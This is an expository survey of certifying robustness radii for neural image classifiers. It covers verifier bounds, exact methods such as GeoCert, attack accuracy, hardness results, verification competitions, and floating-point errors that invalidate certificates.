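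The data points lie almost on a line, and their labels alternate along it. A second coordinate is 0 for one label and a tiny number δ for the other. A network can get every label right by dividing that coordinate by δ, but an adversary can remove this difference by changing the coordinate by only δ. The network must then rely on each point's position along the line. A ReLU network of a fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces along any line, so its output can't alternate often enough to match the labels of many points. With two hidden layers of ten units each, 726 points are enough to guarantee an error.

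Adversarial training can't help if the architecture stays the same, because the theorem covers every choice of weights. But the theorem doesn't show that training fails when engineers enlarge the network along with the data, as they often do. The stable network is also robust only by comparison, since the radius the theorem guarantees it shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data.

A second theorem in the paper shows that for some training sets, a network with nearly minimal training loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can find its outputs on the training points with a probability of success above ½. The algorithm can read the data to any finite precision, but not exactly. In the example, whether a network of the given size can fit the labels depends on whether δ is zero or positive, and no finite number of digits can distinguish zero from a sufficiently small positive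 δ. This obstacle doesn't arise for data with a fixed number of digits, such as images, because an algorithm can read them exactly.

The networks in this second theorem minimise an ordinary training loss and are different from the stable networks in the first. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether the stable networks nearly minimise some robust training loss and, if they do, whether an algorithm could compute them efficiently.

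## What can be guaranteed and how tight the bounds are in practice

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of the robustness radius for every network unless P = NP. But for a particular network and input, we can often bound the error of an approximation. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the radius, and a verifier's certified radius is a lower bound, so neither is off by more than a factor of their ratio. For example, if the certified radius is 0.04 and an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.06, both are within a factor of 1.5 of the robustness radius.

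Weng and colleagues measured both bounds in 2018, and on very small networks they also computed the exact distance with Reluplex. One network had two layers with 20 units per layer and classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Over 100 images, the average ℓ∞ distances were 0.0309 certified, 0.0777 exact and 0.0806 by attack. The ratio of the attack's distance to the certified one is 2.6, and nearly all of it comes from the verifier. The attack's distance is 4% too large, while the certified one is 60% too small. (All of these are distances to a randomly chosen rival label, so they can be larger than the robustness radius, which allows any rival label.)

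### Why certified radii are too small

The certified figure comes from Fast-Lin, a verifier by Weng and colleagues. Suppose a hidden unit's weighted sum s can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0 when the input stays in the ball. On that interval, max(0, s) is at most u(s − l)/(u − l), the line that joins its values at the two ends, and at least us/(u − l), a parallel line through the origin. Fast-Lin replaces every such unit with these lines, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. A simple formula gives the largest value of a linear function on a ball, so no solver is needed.

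The lines lose some information, as a small example shows:

F(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 2

On the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around the origin, both weighted sums range from −2r to 2r. The upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + r and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + r, which add up to x₁ + 2r. F is therefore at most 3r − 2, and the certified radius is 2/3. The true maximum of F is 2r − 2, so the robustness radius is 1. Interval arithmetic, a cruder method, bounds each unit separately by 2r. This bounds F by 4r − 2 and certifies a radius of only 1/2, because it does not account for raising x₂ increasing one weighted sum while decreasing the other.

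A complete verifier recovers the lost accuracy by splitting the problem into cases. Each of the two units can be active or inactive, so there are four cases. F is linear in each case and never exceeds 2r − 2, which gives the exact radius. The number of cases can double with every unit, so complete verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds of this kind with splitting, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026).

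### Bisection and its time-outs

With a complete verifier, bisection can narrow the bracket as far as we like. If the lower and upper bounds start at 0.0309 and 0.0806, five answers from the verifier reduce the gap between them to 0.0016, and the upper bound is then at most about 1.05 times the lower bound.

Bisection also works with an incomplete verifier such as Fast-Lin, but then it finds the largest radius the verifier can certify. A failure to certify a radius doesn't mean the radius is unsafe, so we can't use that failure to lower the upper bound on the robustness radius.

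Complete verifiers have a similar problem when they run out of time or memory. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues reduce delays by testing several radii in parallel. When the verifier certifies one radius, it can stop testing all smaller ones, and when it finds an adversarial example at one radius, it can stop testing all larger ones. Time-outs still widen the gap between the largest certified radius and the smallest radius shown to be unsafe.

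They applied this method to 12 commonly used fully connected MNIST networks. On 11 of them, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, a few images have much larger radii than the rest, so an average over images, like those of Weng and colleagues, can be well above the typical radius. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs), complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

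### GeoCert's search through the linear regions

GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, finds the exact radius without bisection. It uses the division of the input space into regions on which the network is linear, but it visits only the regions it needs instead of listing them all:

1. Compute the distance from x to each side of the region that contains x, and put these sides in a queue.
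2. Take the nearest side from the queue. If it lies on the border between two labels, its distance is the radius.
3. Otherwise, cross it into the next region, add that region's sides to the queue, and return to step 2.

We can follow the search on the network F = max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₂) − 2, starting from (−1, −1) in the ℓ∞ norm. The regions are the four quadrants, and the starting quadrant has two sides, both at distance 1. Across the side x₁ = 0, the border between the labels is the line x₁ = 2, at distance 3. Across the side x₂ = 0, it is the line x₂ = 1, at distance 2. Each of these two quadrants shares a side with the last one, also at distance 1. In the last quadrant, the border between the labels is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, at distance 5/3. Nothing in the queue is nearer, so the radius is 5/3.

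The search gives lower and upper bounds on the radius long before it finishes. The distance to the nearest side in the queue is a lower bound (here 1), and the distance to each piece of the border it finds is an upper bound (here 3, then 2, then 5/3). GeoCert can raise the lower bound sooner by adding to each point's distance the margin at that point divided by a bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the label can't change within that extra distance. The lower bound then starts at the value that Fast-Lip, the Lipschitz-based verifier of Weng and colleagues, would certify.

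GeoCert was tested on 128 images with two networks that distinguish ones from sevens. It found the same exact distances as a mixed-integer programming solver, which represents each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1.

| Hidden units | Norm | Fast-Lip | Exact radius | Ratio | GeoCert's time | Solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 1.42 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
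| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.40 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 1.22 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
| 70 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 1.21 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |

Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second. On a third network, with 60 hidden units in three layers, neither exact method finished within five minutes. That network is smaller than the one with 70 units, so the number of units alone doesn't determine the running time. Training also differed, since the first two networks had a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and the third had weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. On five images, GeoCert's lower bound for the third network after five minutes was between 3% and 28% above Fast-Lip's.

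### How close attacks come to the exact distance

An attack can find an adversarial example that is not the nearest one. In the GeoCert experiments, the nearest ℓ2 adversarial examples were on average 31.6% closer than those found by the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack, so the attack's distances were about 46% too large.

Running several attacks and keeping the best result does much better. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact ℓ∞ distances and published the adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. The attacks include Carlini–Wagner, one that only adds random noise, and projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss. They used about 2,300 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways, one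 ordinary and two adversarial. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

The distances found by the pool of attacks were on average 4.09% above the exact ones for MNIST and 2.21% above for CIFAR-10. With faster settings, they were 4.65% and 2.04% above. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

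The errors were also predictable. A straight-line fit from the pool's distance to the exact distance explained about 99% of the variation, so one can correct most of the overestimate. The corrected number is still only an estimate, because all seven attacks may have missed a closer adversarial example.

Marro and Lombardi also left the hardest cases out of the comparison, namely the examples for which the solver failed to prove its distance optimal (about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10). The attacks may have done worse on these. To keep the solver's task manageable, they also used networks so small that the ordinarily trained ones labelled only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

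### Bounds on larger networks

Weng and colleagues' measurements show how the bracket widened with size in 2018. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances, with Fast-Lin as the verifier.

| Network (layers × units) | Certified | Exact | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | – | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
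| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | – | 0.1484 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | – | 0.1303 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | – | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | – | 0.0187 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | – | 0.0218 | 16 |

On the MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, each extra layer lowered the certified radius, while the attack's distance hardly changed. Depth weakens the bounds because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives a recent example on MNIST networks with 256 units per layer. Using interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds changed the output bounds by less than a millionth with two layers, about 6 with four layers, and about 800 with six layers.

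Verifiers have improved greatly since 2018, but recent results rarely take the form of a ratio. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how many questions a verifier settles and how fast. Each question is whether the output can violate a given condition somewhere in a fixed region of inputs, so an answer about a ball gives either a lower or an upper bound on the radius, not both. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between eight teams on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with hardware of equal cost for every tool. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, again say that the contest compares scalability and speed.

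Le and Cao gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image on a quarter of an H100 GPU, because it had settled most of the questions it could solve in the 2025 competition within five minutes. They tested ten four-layer residual networks (networks with connections that skip layers) on 100 MNIST images. The share of images α,β-CROWN certified fell from 82% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.006 to 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008.

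The ten networks differed only in the random seed for training, and all were about 99.4% accurate, but the share of images certified at radius 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The verifier may fail to certify an image because an adversarial example exists or because it needs more time, so this spread could reflect differences in the radii or in how hard the networks are to verify. Either way, we can infer little about one network from a tight bound for another with the same architecture and accuracy.

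Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification*, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 GB, and bounding the output of that network took almost 27 GB on one GPU. The paper also reports a complete proof for a large residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with the weights split between two GPUs. In runs that split the problem into cases, though, the main memory bottleneck was the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each unit, rather than the weights.

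### Does inapproximability make certification hopeless?

Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin and their hardness theorem in the same paper, and the two are consistent. The theorem rules out an algorithm that achieves a certain factor on *every* network, but an algorithm could still achieve a factor of 1.4 on the networks people use and fail on networks that encode set-cover instances. For any single network and input, a trivial algorithm prints the correct radius, though we may not know which number to print.

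Hardness theorems rule out guaranteeing in advance that the ratio will be below 3, or even below 1,000, on the next network, so we have to measure it each time. Unless NP = coNP, every verifier will also fail on certain networks, which have a large radius but no short proof that certifies more than a tiny fraction of it. Soltanalian's theorem shows that small random noise in the weights doesn't make exact verification easy.

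Engineers, in contrast, can choose networks that are easy to certify. On the MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units, adversarial training raised the radius that Fast-Lin certified from 0.022 to 0.173. Other training methods keep a bound on the Lipschitz constant small, so that dividing the margin by the bound gives a useful radius within milliseconds. Murray (2026) tests such networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, where this check certifies about 95% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Murray notes that recent work applies such checks to networks with billions of parameters.

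So certification is not hopeless, but we can't infer from small networks how tight the bounds are on large ones. On the CIFAR-10 network with a ratio of 21, the true distance could be anywhere between the verifier's lower bound of 0.0009 and the attack's upper bound of 0.0187. On the small networks in the same study, the exact distance was much closer to the attack's bound, and UG100 shows the same pattern. Attacks may well be nearly exact on large networks too, with the gap due to loose verifier bounds, but nobody can check this where the exact solvers don't finish. A larger network also has more places for a nearby adversarial example that every attack misses.

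Fast-Lin is only one polynomial-time method, and a better one might certify a much larger radius on the same network, so the ratio of 21 is not evidence of worst-case hardness either.

### Classifiers with a proved approximation factor

Some simpler classifiers allow a guarantee in advance. A polynomial threshold classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a polynomial in the input coordinates. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) study the ℓ∞ radius of such classifiers in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*.

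A polynomial of degree 1 has the form b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ + c. The best attack changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its coefficient. The exact radius is therefore the absolute value of the polynomial at x divided by |b₁| + … + |bₙ|. For 3x₁ − x₂ + 2 at the origin, it is 2/4 = 0.5.

For degree 2, the exact problem is NP-hard because of the products of coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of inputs. Given a radius δ, the algorithm either proves that δ is safe or finds an adversarial example within a distance of a constant times δ√(log n). Bisection on δ then gives the radius within about the same factor.

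The algorithm first relaxes the problem by replacing each coordinate of the change to the input with a vector of length at most δ, and the constant 1 with a fixed unit vector u₀. Products of coordinates become inner products of vectors. Finding the best vectors is a semidefinite program, which can be solved in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Every real change to the input corresponds to a choice of vectors, so if even the best vectors can't change the sign of the polynomial, δ is safe.

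Otherwise, the algorithm has to turn the vectors back into numbers. It takes each vector's component along u₀ and adds the inner product of the rest of the vector with a random Gaussian vector. The product of two of these numbers equals, on average, the inner product of their vectors, so the polynomial's average value equals the optimum of the relaxation, and a few attempts are enough to reach that value. Each random term has a standard deviation of at most δ. The largest of n such terms is typically of order δ√(log n), which explains the factor. For n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the largest is usually between 3 and 4 standard deviations.

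A much better factor seems unlikely. Enlarging the ball by a factor γ multiplies a purely quadratic polynomial by up to γ², so an algorithm with factor γ for the radius would give one with factor γ² for maximising such polynomials over inputs of ±1. The best known factor for that problem is of order log n, and achieving a factor of some fixed power of log n is impossible unless every problem in NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. The hardness for degree 2 is therefore mild compared with that for ReLU networks, where the radius is hard to approximate even within an exponential factor.

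Restricting the adversary can help as much as simplifying the classifier. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) consider networks whose hidden units output 1 or −1, depending on the sign of their weighted sum. The adversary covers a rectangle of the image with a single colour c, which can be any real number.

For a fixed position of the rectangle, the weighted sum of each unit in the first hidden layer has the form mc + q, where c is the rectangle's colour, so the unit's output changes at most once, at c = −q/m. For example, if two such units have the sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, their outputs change at −1 and −1.5, which divides the possible colours into three intervals. Later layers receive only these outputs, so the label can't change within an interval. Running the network on −1.6, −1.5 and −1, one colour from each interval,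 therefore gives the label for every colour. With N units in the first layer, N + 1 runs are enough for each position, and there are at most as many positions as pixels.

Such a network effectively has a single input, c. Depth doesn't make the problem hard, because a layer of sign units can't create new breakpoints when its inputs are constant between the existing ones. In a ReLU network, by contrast, each layer can double the number of linear pieces.

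If the adversary may choose every covered pixel separately, the problem becomes NP-complete. In Goyal and Dutta's reduction from satisfiability, the rectangle covers the whole image, and the first layer maps each pixel to true if its value is at least 127.5 and to false otherwise.

### Certificates that rounding invalidates

Almost all verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic can therefore be false for the network as it actually runs.

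Murray tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It certifies a radius ε if the margin is larger than L · ε, where L is a bound on the Lipschitz constant. L is usually too high, but this slack does not always absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With 32-bit numbers, the radii of these certificates were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. At the radii people normally use, a search found no false certificates for test images.

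Someone who controls the weights can create false certificates at those radii too. Murray added one million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and chose output biases to cancel the effect. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic and doesn't change the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the small signal that determines the label. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labels differently when run in 32-bit arithmetic. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9% of those issued) for CIFAR-10.

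A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and requires the margin to exceed L · ε by at least that much. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the search refuted and still takes milliseconds per image. It loses few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements of the network before deployment recover most of those lost.

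Other verifiers also make errors of this kind. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark designed to expose floating-point errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. They also report that in the 2025 competition, the same verification run sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

Upper bounds on the radius are easier to protect from rounding errors, because one can confirm an adversarial example by running the deployed network on it, on the same hardware, and checking the label.
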